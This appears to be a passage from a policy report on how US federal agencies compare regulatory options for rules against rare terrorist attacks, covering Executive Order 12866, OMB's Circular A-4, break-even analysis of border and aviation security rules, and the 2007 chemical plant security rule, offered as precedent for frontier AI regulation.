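# How US agencies compared options in rules against rare attacks and disasters, and what this implies for frontier AI

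## What a federal agency must show when it compares regulatory options

A regulatory impact analysis sets out the costs, benefits and alternatives of a US federal agency's rule. For decades, agencies have had to prepare one for their costliest rules, including those on car safety, drinking water and food labels. The alternatives analysis is the part that compares the chosen rule with other options, including weaker and stricter ones. For this part, the agency's economists estimate how often a harm occurs, how much less often it would occur under each option, and what each option would cost.

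Agencies can compare regulatory options tolerably well when the harm happens often. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year, and an economist can use that record to compare two brake standards. A rule against terrorist attacks on chemical plants has to go through the same review, but nobody can say with any confidence how likely an attack is. Agencies have written many such rules since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their analyses of those rules are the nearest precedents for comparing options for rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No agency has a settled way to make that comparison.

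### Executive Order 12866 and OIRA

President Clinton signed Executive Order 12866 on 30 September 1993. As Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, the order has since required agencies to assess the costs, benefits and other impacts of their major rules, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, oversees the process. President Reagan first imposed a general duty of this kind in 1981.

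Agencies must do the full analysis only for an "economically significant" rule. According to *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a sheet of frequently asked questions for agencies, a rule qualifies if the agency expects it to have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or to materially harm the economy, a sector of it, jobs, public health or several other listed interests. (President Biden raised the figure to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump revoked the change in January 2025.) Either costs or benefits can meet the dollar threshold. An agency that cannot quantify the benefit of airport scanners still knows what they cost, and that cost alone can make the full analysis mandatory.

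For such a rule, the agency must assess the plan and its feasible alternatives, including improvements to the existing rule and steps other than regulation, and explain why it prefers the plan. The White House primer *Regulatory Impact Analysis* adds that agencies must consider a range of options that includes not regulating, and should select the one with the largest net benefits (benefits minus costs), with some regard to who gains and who loses.

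The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office inside OMB, reads this analysis. It normally reviews a significant rule twice, before the agency proposes it and before the agency makes it final. Its staff pass the draft to other departments, ask for changes, and can send the rule back. They have 90 days, or 45 if they have already reviewed the same material. The review can be extended once by 30 days with the written approval of OMB's director, or at the request of the agency's head, according to OMB's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* (2025). Companies and campaigners can put their case to OIRA during the review. *New OIRA Guidance Seeks Greater Public Participation in Review of Proposed Regulations* (Petersen, 2026) reports new guidance from the office meant to make that easier.

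The proper scope of OIRA review and benefit-cost analysis is still debated. Graham and Noe (2026), both former OIRA officials, treat the benefits of OIRA's managerial role as generally agreed, but they ask how important a rule must be to justify review and when an agency should have to perform a benefit-cost analysis.

Executive Order 12866 is an instruction from the President to his own agencies, and nobody can sue to enforce it. Judges do look at the analysis when a company challenges a rule under ordinary administrative law, so a careless analysis can still hurt the agency's case. If a statute requires an agency to act, it must do so whatever the net benefits. The order exempts rules on military and foreign affairs functions, but it covers domestic security rules. In an emergency, or when a legal deadline is too short for normal review, an agency need only comply as far as is practicable.

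### Which options an agency has to consider

President Clinton's order left the method largely open. OMB supplied it on 17 September 2003 in Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis, which drew on earlier guidance from the Reagan, Bush and Clinton administrations.

OMB's Circular lists ways an agency could vary a rule. The agency can make the same requirement more or less strict. It can ask less of small firms than of large ones, or vary the requirement by region. It can also change the compliance date. A later date means losing the rule's benefits in the meantime, but an extra year may save a great deal of money for an industry that plans its production a year ahead. Finally, the agency can change the method of enforcement, for example by choosing between on-site inspections and periodic reports.

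Other entries on the list concern the form of the rule. A design standard might require a plant to build a fence of a certain height. A performance standard sets a required result, such as keeping intruders from reaching the chlorine tank before guards arrive, and lets the plant choose how to achieve it. OMB generally prefers performance standards because firms can choose the cheapest way to comply, but it also tells agencies to count the cost of checking compliance. That cost can be high for security rules, because the required result is defeating an attack that may never happen.

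The agency should also consider market instruments, such as fees, tradable permits, changes in legal liability and compulsory insurance. It should ask whether disclosure requirements or a standard system of tests and ratings would be enough without direct regulation. OMB favours these information measures where the underlying problem is that buyers or the public do not know enough.

No agency could analyse every combination of these in full, and OMB accepts that the number of options is a matter of judgement. It sets a working minimum of three: the preferred option, a stricter one that achieves more and presumably costs more, and a weaker one that costs less. If a rule has several distinct provisions, the agency should evaluate them separately, so that the benefits of one don't hide the fact that another is useless. Even if the law forbids an option that would otherwise look best, the agency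 should identify the legal constraint and estimate what it costs society.

### The baseline and the step between options

An agency measures each cost and benefit of a rule against a baseline, which is its best account of what the world would look like without the rule. That world may differ from the present, because markets change, other rules come into force, and firms may take the same precautions without being required to. If most chemical plants would have built fences anyway, a rule that requires fences costs little and achieves little. Where more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice affects the result, OMB asks agencies to consider presenting the costs and benefits against each.

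A rule that mostly restates what a statute already requires seems to have no costs or effects when it is compared with a world in which the statute exists. OMB's solution is to use a baseline from before the statute, so that the analysis counts the real costs.

It is not enough to show that the preferred option beats the baseline. The agency must also make an incremental comparison, which sets the extra cost of each option against its extra benefit over the next less strict one. Some invented figures, in millions of dollars a year, show why:

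| Option | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit | Extra cost of the step | Extra benefit of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 100 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Middle | 150 | 420 | 270 | 50 | 120 |
| Stricter | 400 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 80 |

All three options have benefits above their costs. An agency that wanted the strictest could truthfully report that it has $500 million in benefits and $400 million in costs. Only the last two columns show that moving to the strictest option adds $250 million in costs and $80 million in benefits. An analysis that reports only one option's totals can justify having a rule, but not the agency's choice among the options. This problem recurs throughout the record on security rules.

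### Putting numbers on benefits

OMB says agencies should state a rule's benefits in money if they can. If they cannot, they should use physical units, such as injuries or days of lost production avoided. If they cannot do that either, they should describe the benefits in words and explain why those benefits matter.

Agencies convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life. This figure measures what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. It does not put a price on any particular person, and OMB acknowledges in the Circular that the name is misleading. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death among them on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists infer such figures mostly from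 how much more employers pay for slightly more dangerous jobs. In 2003 OMB put most estimates between about $1 million and $10 million, and several agencies have since gone above that range as prices and incomes rose. A figure drawn from the wages of roofers and miners may not fit deaths in a terrorist attack, because people may pay more to avoid some ways of dying than others.

If an agency cannot value an important benefit at all, OMB asks for a threshold analysis, which most agencies call break-even analysis. The agency works out how large that benefit would have to be for the rule's total benefits to cover its costs.

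OMB expects a more thorough analysis of uncertainty for rules with larger effects. For a smaller rule, the agency may only need to describe the main unknowns, or change one assumption at a time and see whether the result changes. For a rule with annual effects of $1 billion or more, OMB wants a formal quantitative analysis, in which the agency assigns probability distributions to the uncertain inputs and calculates the resulting distribution of outcomes, often by computer simulation. Where data are limited, the agency can use a structured process to get probability estimates from experts. OMB acknowledges that scientific uncertainty is sometimes too great even for this. The agency may then present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is, and it may treat delaying the decision to gather more evidence as an option with its own costs and benefits.

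### The version in force, and ten repeals for each new rule

OMB briefly replaced the 2003 Circular. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), OMB issued a revision of more than 90 pages on 9 November 2023, which applied to proposed and interim final rules from 1 March 2024 and to other final rules from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text. OMB's memorandum doing this is dated 12 February in the White House's list of memoranda, so the revision had applied to those other final rules for about six weeks. As of July 2026, the list included no later replacement.

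The change of version affects how agencies value benefits that arrive years later. Under the 2003 text, agencies discount future benefits at 3 and at 7 per cent a year, while the 2023 revision had a default of 2 per cent. Preventing a $100 million loss thirty years from now is worth about $55 million today at 2 per cent, $41 million at 3 per cent and $13 million at 7 per cent. Calls for an update continue. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026) contains the comments Cordes made as one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft. He supported a revision, with some caveats.

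President Trump restored the old Circular in one subsection of Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025). The order also requires an agency that proposes or issues a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, and to offset the new costs by eliminating existing costs. For fiscal year 2025, the total cost of each agency's new rules, net of repeals, had to be significantly less than zero. From fiscal year 2026, OMB's director sets a cap on this net cost for each agency.

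Executive Order 12866 remains in force. OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) states that agencies must still weigh benefits as well as costs and issue rules only when the benefits justify the costs. But the cap counts only costs, so an agency choosing between the weaker and middle options in the table above now has a reason unrelated to net benefits to take the weaker one, which requires $50 million less in savings from elsewhere.

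President Trump's order exempts regulations that concern the armed forces, foreign affairs, immigration, national security or homeland security, but two months later OMB read the national and homeland security part narrowly. The agency must show in its benefit-cost analysis that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit. If the rule has the force of law, OIRA and the agency must also agree that it qualifies for the "good cause" exception, which lets an agency skip the usual public comment when comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

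The second condition is hard to meet for a security rule that an agency has time to propose, open to comment and revise, because good cause is a reason for skipping those steps. The exemption therefore best suits hurried rules. It also doesn't let the agency skip the analysis, which the agency needs in order to claim it. An agency that fails the test can still ask OMB's director for an exemption, or point to a statute that requires the rule by a fixed date.

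In a further order on 18 February 2025, President Trump extended OIRA review to independent agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had long been exempt. OMB's guidance therefore includes them among the agencies subject to the ten-repeal requirement.

### Why rare attacks are hard to fit into the method

OMB knew in 2003 that some risks would fit the method badly. When it asked the public to comment on its guidelines for regulatory analysis, in its *Draft 2003 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits* (2003), it also asked about emerging risks. The first difficulty with rare attacks is that there are few past events from which to estimate their probability. If an industry has gone twenty years without an attack, and the yearly probability was constant, that record rules out only probabilities above about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Yearly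 probabilities of one in ten and one in a million both remain possible, though twenty years without an attack are more likely at the lower one. If a successful attack would cost $5 billion, a rule that halves the risk is worth anything from almost nothing to about $350 million a year. That range is too wide to rank the three options in the table.

Rare accidents share this problem, but engineers can partly work around it. A reactor accident needs a sequence of failures in pumps, valves and power supplies, and engineers can multiply together the recorded failure rates of each. This method doesn't work for attacks, because attackers look at the defences and go where they are weakest. A fence round one plant may send them to another plant or a railway station, in which case the country gains less than the plant does. It may also persuade them to give up, in which case the country gains more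 than a count of attackers stopped at the fence would suggest. The benefit of a stricter option therefore depends on the defences at every other target. So does the baseline, which must also include a guess about what attackers would have chosen to do without the rule.

Secrecy makes both problems worse. OMB wants an analysis open enough for a competent outsider to follow how the agency reached its numbers, but the best evidence about an attacker's intentions may be intelligence that the agency cannot publish. The comparison of options is also sensitive, because a frank account of what the weaker option fails to stop is useful to attackers. The agency then either leaves out the crucial number or expects outsiders to take it on trust.

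Federal agencies have met these difficulties in four different settings. The Department of Homeland Security wrote its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards of 2007 (CFATS) under a statute that specified the form of the rule and gave the department six months to issue it. The Transportation Security Administration formally compared ways of screening air passengers only after it had put body scanners into airports and a federal court had ordered it to take public comment. The health and agriculture departments control dangerous pathogens through a list of "select agents", so their options are mostly to add an agent, remove one or move one into a stricter tier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must ensure adequate protection at nuclear power plants regardless of cost, and it applies a cost-benefit test to many of the requirements it imposes beyond that level.

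## Break-even analysis: comparing options without a probability of attack

In the first years after September 2001, US border officials had little interest in detailed benefit-cost analysis. Jennifer Baxter, a consultant who worked on rules for Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security, recalled a general sense that any rule that might prevent another 9/11 was worth its cost. In 2005 OMB began to examine the costs and benefits of these rules more closely, and CBP turned to break-even analysis. Baxter gave this account at a November 2011 workshop on the agency's methods. Her slides are in the workshop proceedings, *Assessing the Benefits of U.S. Customs and Border Protection Regulatory Actions* (2012), published by RAND, a non-profit research organisation.

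The agency calculates how much a security rule would have to reduce the probability of an attack for the benefits to equal the costs. Officials then judge whether the rule could achieve that reduction.

### The formulas

Suppose that a rule costs C dollars a year and that a successful attack causes a loss of L dollars. Without the rule the yearly probability of an attack is p, and with the rule it is q. The rule's expected yearly benefit is then (p − q) × L. The rule breaks even when this benefit equals C, which means that:

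p − q = C / L

The agency can estimate both C and L, and it doesn't need to know p or q separately. To break even, the rule must prevent one attack every L/C years. If a rule costs $50 million a year and an attack would cost $5 billion, the rule must lower the yearly probability of an attack by one percentage point, or prevent one attack a century. If C/L is above one, it is the number of attacks the rule must prevent each year.

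Sometimes a model supplies the expected yearly loss from attacks of every kind without the rule. Call this A. A rule that removes a fraction R of the risk then saves R × A each year, so it breaks even when:

R = C / A

If C is larger than A, the rule cannot break even, because it would cost more than preventing every attack in the model would save. When there is only one kind of attack, A equals p × L and the two formulas are equivalent.

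### Why break-even analysis can test one rule but cannot rank two

In an invented example, option 1 costs $200 million a year, option 2 is stricter and costs $500 million a year, and a successful attack costs $10 billion. Option 1 breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of an attack by 2 percentage points, which means preventing one attack every 50 years on average. Option 2 has to lower it by 5 points, which means preventing one every 20 years.

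OMB also asks for an incremental comparison, so an agency that finds both figures believable should still compare option 2 with option 1 before choosing it. Option 2 costs another $300 million a year, and to be worth that it must remove 3 points more than option 1 does. Break-even analysis gives the agency this target but doesn't show whether option 2 would meet it.

The table below shows the two options' net benefits, in millions of dollars a year, under four guesses about how well they work. In every case, the assumed probability of an attack without any rule is 10 per cent a year.

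| Option 1 removes | Option 2 removes | Net benefit of option 1 | Net benefit of option 2 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 6 points | 200 | 100 | Option 1 |
| 4 points | 8 points | 200 | 300 | Option 2 |
| 1 point | 6 points | −100 | 100 | Option 2 |
| 1 point | 4 points | −100 | −100 | Neither |

The break-even figures are 2 points and 5 points in every row. Both options pass their break-even tests in the first two rows, but the better option changes because option 2 works better in the second row than in the first. An agency with no estimate of how well each option works cannot know which row describes its situation.

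Ranking the options by their break-even figures only ranks them by cost, cheapest first, because the agency divides every cost by the same L. Two options with the same cost get the same figure even if one of them is useless. According to Baxter, the method's two basic flaws are that it allows no meaningful comparison of alternatives with similar costs and that it cannot show whether a rule is economically efficient.

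An agency can still rule out some options this way. If nobody thinks the yearly probability of an attack is above 4 per cent, option 2 fails, because it must cut that probability by 5 percentage points to break even and even a perfect rule could cut it by only 4. Option 1 could still break even by halving the risk. Baxter thought the method was most useful in extreme cases like this, where the cost is very large compared with what is at risk. She also thought it useful where a rule has other benefits that the agency can measure, such as shorter queues, because the agency can subtract those from the cost and work out how much the rule must improve security to justify the rest.

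### The land-border document rule

A break-even figure is easier to judge against a baseline. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, tried to provide one for the Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative, a rule on travel documents at the land borders. At the time, US citizens and many visitors from Canada, Mexico and Bermuda could enter the country without a passport. In 2004, Congress had told the Department of Homeland Security to plan a reliable way to check identity and citizenship. CBP and the State Department proposed to require a passport, a new passport card or one of CBP's "trusted traveler" cards.

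LaTourrette and Willis took their baseline from a model that Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. The firm also sponsored their research centre. The model pairs 37 kinds of attack, from a 600-pound bomb to a five-kiloton nuclear weapon, with more than 3,000 targets in US cities. Twice a year, the firm asks experts to judge the overall chance of an attack and the relative likelihood of each city, type of target and method. Methods that take more money, skill and time get a lower likelihood. Physical models then estimate the deaths, injuries and damage from each pairing. The firm weights each loss by its probability and adds up the results.

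On its standard setting, the model gave an average of 450 deaths, more than 8,000 injuries and $1.3 billion of property losses a year. The average includes rare catastrophes, so most years would have far fewer casualties and smaller losses. Still, 450 deaths a year is equivalent to an attack as deadly as 9/11 every six or seven years. The estimate of deaths is based on the judgement of the firm's experts.

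LaTourrette and Willis valued each death at $3 million or $6 million, added values for injuries, and calculated an expected loss of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. CBP's preferred version of the rule cost about $360 million a year. It therefore had to remove 7 to 13 per cent of the terrorism risk in the model to break even.

They then repeated the analysis with half and then double the risk, and with a narrower valuation that counts only medical costs and lost output. The table gives the required percentage reduction for three of their five ways of valuing casualties.

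| Value of deaths and injuries | Half the standard risk | Standard risk | Double the standard risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost output only | 35 | 17 | 8.7 |
| $3 million per death, injuries valued from wage studies | 26 | 13 | 6.6 |
| $6 million per death, injuries valued by lost quality of life | 14 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

The full range, from 3.5 to 35 per cent, is tenfold, and it probably understates the uncertainty. LaTourrette and Willis acknowledged that the uncertainty in the risk level is hard to characterise. They chose to try half and double the estimated risk, but nothing in the model shows that the true risk lies between those values.

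The model also covers only losses that commercial insurers normally pay for, so it leaves out government buildings and staff, shoppers and hotel guests, damage to homes, psychological harm and losses that spread through the wider economy. Including them would raise A and lower the required reduction. The $360 million cost leaves out any trade with Canada and Mexico that was lost because the border became harder to cross. Including that would raise both the cost and the required reduction.

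It is hard to judge how demanding a 7 to 13 per cent reduction is, because the figure is a share of all the terrorism risk in the model and a document check at land crossings can affect only part of that risk. If, say, a fifth of the risk came from attackers who would enter through a land crossing, the rule would have to remove 35 to 65 per cent of that fifth. LaTourrette and Willis did not estimate how much risk the rule would remove, and said that a break-even analysis can show only what a rule needs to achieve.

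The cost figures also show that the method helps little in choosing between versions of the rule. Accepting only the passport book would have cost about $320 million a year, $40 million less than CBP's preferred version. Dividing that difference by the study's range of losses shows that the preferred version had to remove a further 0.8 to 1.5 per cent of the risk to justify its extra cost. Requiring documents from children under 16 as well would have added $60 million, so it would have had to remove another 1.2 to 2.2 per cent. The calculation doesn't show whether accepting passport cards, or requiring documents from children, would reduce the risk by that much.

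### What the formulas assume about attacks

In *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, Farrow and Shapiro (2009) objected that the department's break-even analyses rest on key assumptions it leaves implicit. The simple ratio C/L depends on several such assumptions.

The break-even result depends most on the choice of attack. LaTourrette and Willis showed this with a nuclear example, in which they assumed the border rule cost $425 million a year. Across the model's 740 nuclear scenarios, the average loss was $42 billion, so the rule had to prevent one detonation every 100 years to break even. Against the worst scenario, with a loss of $625 billion, it had to prevent one about every 1,400 years. The second target sounds much easier to meet, although the rule and its cost are the same. The worst scenario is presumably also much less likely than the average one, but the formula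 doesn't account for that.

For its proposed rule on ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that bombers have used as an explosive, the department based L on the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). It then worked out how often such a bombing would have to happen to offset the cost of the programme. A real attack is a better basis for L than an imagined one, and this attack is plainly of the type that the rule addresses. But an agency that uses one of the country's deadliest bombings as its standard case will get a low break-even figure. For rules meant to keep dangerous people out of the country, no type of attack is an obvious choice, and Baxter noted that it may be hard to capture the full range of things such people might do.

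A second assumption is that the rule stops every attack. To break even, Option 1 in the invented example has to lower the annual probability of an attack by 2 percentage points. If the baseline risk is 2 per cent a year, it can do that only by preventing all attacks. If it stops one attack in ten, the baseline has to be 20 per cent, or one attack every five years. An agency that reports only "one attack every 50 years" hides this assumption, and readers may compare the figure with the number of attacks they expect instead of the number the rule would stop.

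Break-even analysis can also understate a rule's benefit, because a rule may make attacks smaller without making them rarer. If fewer terrorists can enter the country, those who do may attempt an attack that needs fewer people. In his workshop slides, James Hammitt, an economist at Harvard and Toulouse, wrote the benefit as the sum of the gain from lower probability and the gain from lower losses, but the ratio C/L accounts only for lower probability.

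Attackers can also move to other targets. Suppose that half of the attackers whom option 1 stops attack a less well defended target instead and cause a loss of $6 billion. Each attack stopped then saves the country $7 billion on average instead of $10 billion, so the option has to remove 2.9 points instead of 2 to break even. For the border rule, an attacker's obvious alternative is to cross somewhere other than an official crossing. The National Academies note that someone who cannot buy the chemicals for a bomb may use a vehicle, a gun or a knife, or go elsewhere.

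LaTourrette and Willis argued that C/A is better suited to this than C/L because A covers many targets and methods, so moving risk from one target to another does not count as a reduction. That is true of R as defined, but estimating R still requires predicting where the attackers will go.

Deterrence adds to the benefit, since some attackers may give up altogether, but it leaves almost no evidence. If a rule cut the yearly probability of an attack from 10 to 8 per cent, exactly the reduction option 1 needs to break even, the chance of a decade without an attack would rise from 35 to 43 per cent. Ten years without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the rule had worked, so officials can rarely check a break-even judgement afterwards.

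The last large assumption is whether to count indirect losses. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, estimate that 9/11 caused about $20 billion in losses from deaths, about $30 billion in physical damage and between $50 billion and $150 billion in wider losses to the US economy. An agency that counts only deaths and damage would use an L of $50 billion, while one that counts everything could use $200 billion. The first agency would conclude that the same rule must prevent four times as many attacks to break even.

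Agencies have reasons to be careful with the larger figure. Baxter pointed out that most economic studies of attacks measure the output lost in one region, even though other regions gain some of it. CBP's analysts therefore often counted only casualties and property, and accepted that L would be too low. Others at the workshop thought that agencies were leaving out real harm, such as anxiety or the burden on people who drive because they are afraid to fly. Officials in the department also tended to believe that people would pay more to avoid death by terrorism than death at work, which would raise L too. Baxter said that the research did not necessarily support that belief.

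### Mueller and Stewart's use of the method

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, have used break-even analysis mainly to argue that the United States spends too much on security. They add an estimate of effectiveness, R, and solve for the probability of attack that would justify the spending:

p = C / (L × R)

Mueller and Stewart's first large application of break-even analysis, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), covered the whole increase in US government spending on domestic security after 9/11, about $75 billion a year. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had removed half of the risk, and that the new spending had removed a further 45 per cent of it. The table shows how many attacks would have to succeed without the security measures for the new spending to break even.

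| Loss per attack | Comparable attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Generous figure for a small bombing | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | London, 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 9/11 | About 1 a year |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal, New York | 1 every 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart concluded that the spending fails the test in almost every case. They argued that even if a fear of nuclear terrorism makes the bottom row persuasive, the sensible response is to spend money on preventing nuclear terrorism, not tens of billions a year on general protection.

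The same spending may prevent some small attacks, a few large ones and, very rarely, a catastrophe. These benefits add up, so the rows are not alternatives. The measures break even if attacks of all sizes would together have cost about $167 billion a year without them.

That is far more than the $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion in the insurers' model, but the model describes the risk that remained in 2006, when most of the new measures were already working. Mueller and Stewart assume that only 5 per cent of the original risk remained. If the insurers' figures are that 5 per cent, the new spending was saving between $24 billion and $47 billion a year. The spending still fails the test, but by a factor of two or three rather than thirty or more, and the uninsured losses missing from the model could close much of the gap. The comparison is rough, since the figures come from different years and count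 different losses. But it shows that their generous assumption about effectiveness also limits what we can infer from a quiet record, because the more effective the measures are, the less that record indicates about the danger without them.

Mueller and Stewart anticipated the objection that security measures might be why there were so few attacks. They replied that the measures would have to be preventing more than 3,000 deaths a year for terrorism to approach the level of risk that regulators conventionally treat as unacceptable. They thought this implausible, because even if every plot uncovered in the United States since 9/11 had succeeded, the toll would have been much lower. This is a good reply for known plots, but a weaker one for people who never began to plot because they expected to fail.

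An assessment of $75 billion of spending as a whole is also little help in judging any one rule, and Mueller and Stewart accepted that particular measures might be worth their cost. Their later paper on aircraft hijacking is more useful for comparing options because it estimates how well each measure works.

Stewart and Mueller treated aviation security as a series of layers, each with some chance of stopping hijackers who plan to crash an airliner into a building. They assumed a 10 per cent chance for each of eleven checks before boarding, 5 per cent for the passengers, 10 per cent for the crew, 1 per cent for any police officer aboard and 75 per cent for the hardened cockpit door. If the layers work independently, together they stop 93 per cent of attempts. Stewart and Mueller then asked how much protection each of three further measures would add, and how often an attack costing $50 billion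 would have to succeed without security to justify that measure.

| Measure | Cost per year | Added risk reduction | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second barrier in front of the cockpit door | $13.5 million | 5 points | 1 every 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 points | About 1 every 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 point | More than 2 a year |

Break-even analysis can rank these three measures because they all aim at the same attack. The loss L is the same for each, so their order depends only on cost and effectiveness. The barrier costs less than $3 million for each percentage point of risk it removes, armed pilots cost $11 million and air marshals cost $1.2 billion. That order holds at any probability of attack. The probability matters only for deciding how many of the measures to adopt.

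Stewart and Mueller also made something close to the incremental comparison that OMB wants. They estimated that a package that included barriers, doubled the budget for armed pilots and cut the air marshals' budget to a quarter would add 5.8 points of risk reduction. Keeping all the air marshals would raise this to 5.9 points and cost another $900 million a year. On those rounded figures, the extra marshals would be worth the money only if there would otherwise be about 18 such hijackings a year.

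This comparison depends on effectiveness figures that the two authors largely assumed. They said that the layers may not be independent, which a fuller model would have to allow for. When they tested other values, the barrier added between 3 and 15 points and air marshals added between zero and 2, so the barrier stayed far ahead even with its lowest value and the marshals' highest. Few rules will produce a gap this wide. If two options differ in cost by a factor of two, errors of this size in the effectiveness figures could easily reverse their ranking.

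Critics have argued that calculations like these fail against attackers who adapt. Stewart and Mueller answered that many terrorists are less clever and adaptable than people suppose, citing interviews with officials in Spain and Britain who described militants as poor planners. They added that terrorists' choice of target often looks random to anyone trying to predict it. This may well be true of most small attacks, but it is a weaker defence in a study of hijackers organised enough to take over an airliner, especially since the case for the extra barrier assumes a trained and athletic team that rushes the cockpit in the seconds when the door is open.

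### How far agencies should go beyond it

Farrow and Shapiro wanted security rules to move towards explicit benefit-cost analysis, but accepted that this would be difficult. CBP was also interested in making this move, and asked the experts at the 2011 workshop how to do it.

They mostly defended break-even analysis. Hammitt argued that it uses the same information as a benefit-cost analysis, arranged differently. A full analysis puts a probability distribution on the likelihood of attack and calculates net benefits, while a break-even analysis calculates the likelihood at which net benefits are zero. If nobody knows the likelihood, break-even analysis is the more honest presentation. Others suggested giving officials both, so that they could see how far the best guess of the likelihood was from the break-even point. According to the recommendations in the RAND proceedings, a full benefit-cost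 analysis of such rules is probably neither attainable nor desirable.

This is a sound defence of the method as a test of one rule, but the defenders mostly conceded the criticism that it cannot rank options. One participant, drawing on a paper by Cass Sunstein, then the head of OIRA, said that net benefits are usually too uncertain for the numbers to help much in distinguishing between feasible rules, and that the search for an optimal level of regulation is misleading. On that view, an agency should explain logically how its rule would reduce attacks, quantify the costs and the largest effects, and stop there. An agency that does only this cannot use its analysis to explain why it preferred its rule to a slightly weaker or stricter one.

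The department's own risk analysts, Tony Cheesebrough and Ryan Wise, thought the department could go further and estimate how much risk each option would remove. They proposed breaking an attack into steps, such as entering the country, moving a weapon and striking, and asking experts how likely each security programme is to fail at each step. Analysts would then rerun the model with each option in place. One of their slides compares the border rule with two alternatives this way, using made-up data. Because the department had already built the models, Cheesebrough and Wise expected the analysis of the border rule to take intelligence analysts 4 to 12 hours and programme staff 8 to 24.

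Their approach would supply the estimate that break-even analysis lacks, but they acknowledged its weaknesses. The people who know most about a programme often run it, and so have an interest in rating it highly. Much of the intelligence is classified, so outsiders could not check the result. The model also treats attackers' preferences as fixed until experts update them. Another participant doubted that expert judgement could supply the estimate at all, saying "if the experts don't know, your eliciting isn't going to help".

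The workshop's most practical suggestion was to collect evidence on effectiveness while introducing a rule. An agency can run a pilot, phase the rule in by region, or issue an interim final rule, which takes effect without the usual prior proposal and public comment. It can then compare places or periods with and without the rule. For the reasons given above, these comparisons will seldom reveal a change in the number of attacks, but they could show how often inspectors catch false documents under each option, which is one measure of how well the options work.

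In 2018 the department still used break-even analysis for much of its work on major terrorism rules. The National Academies reported that specialists saw its adoption as a step forward and wanted the department to go further. They also observed that none of OMB's accepted methods, including full benefit-cost analysis, establishes by itself the link between a rule's requirements and the benefit an agency expects.

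## Chemical plant security: when Congress fixes the main choice and the deadline

The summary of costs and benefits that the Department of Homeland Security published with its 2007 chemical plant rule contains no break-even analysis or comparison of options. Congress had chosen the form of the rule before the department's economists began work, and had given the department six months to finish.

### What Congress decided in Section 550

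Until October 2006, the federal government had no power to regulate security at most chemical plants. The Coast Guard covered some plants on the waterfront, and the Environmental Protection Agency regulated chemical accidents but not attacks. Members of Congress had introduced bills in four successive Congresses but could not agree on how to regulate the plants. Congress then gave the Department of Homeland Security this authority in Section 550 of the department's annual appropriations act, which President Bush signed on 4 October 2006.

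*Chemical Facility Security* (Shea and Tatelman, 2008) explained the section to Congress. The department had to issue "risk-based performance standards", which become stricter as a plant's risk rises. They applied only to plants that the department judged to pose a high security risk. Each plant had to assess its vulnerabilities and write a security plan, and the department had to approve both and inspect the plant. It could fine a plant that didn't comply and eventually close it. Congress exempted waterworks, sewage plants, military and Energy Department sites, plants under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and port facilities already under the Coast Guard's rules. The department's authority would expire after three years.

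Congress also barred the department from rejecting a plan because a particular security measure was present or absent, so the department could tell a plant that its perimeter was too weak but could not require a fence.

These provisions removed most of the alternatives on OMB's list. The department had no reason to compare performance standards with design standards, or inspections with periodic reports, because Congress had already chosen. It could still decide which plants counted as high-risk, how many risk tiers to create, how much to require in each, and which chemicals, in what amounts, a plant had to report. These were large decisions, since the department thought the rule might cover anywhere from 1,500 to 6,500 plants.

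The most contested option was "inherently safer technology", which means using less of a dangerous chemical or replacing it with a safer one. Environmental groups argued that a plant with less poison gas to release is a less attractive target. Industry groups replied that the choice of chemicals is a business and process safety decision that the government should leave to the company. Section 550 doesn't mention the subject, but its ban on requiring particular measures meant the department could not order a plant to switch. New Jersey required plants to consider inherently safer technology. The department's published summary does not estimate the federal ban's cost to society, although OMB asks for such an estimate.

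By calling for an interim final rule, Congress also freed the department from having to propose the rule and take comments first. The department still invited comments through an advance notice in December 2006, which included draft text and some cost estimates, and received 106 replies. But the procedure removed another occasion for comparing options. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires an agency to describe alternatives that would be easier on small businesses, but only if the agency has to publish a proposed rule. The Small Business Administration's advocacy office asked for this analysis, and the department answered that the Act did not require it. The department did study a sample of 350 plants and found that 36 to 41 per cent belonged to small businesses.

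### From questionnaire to inspection

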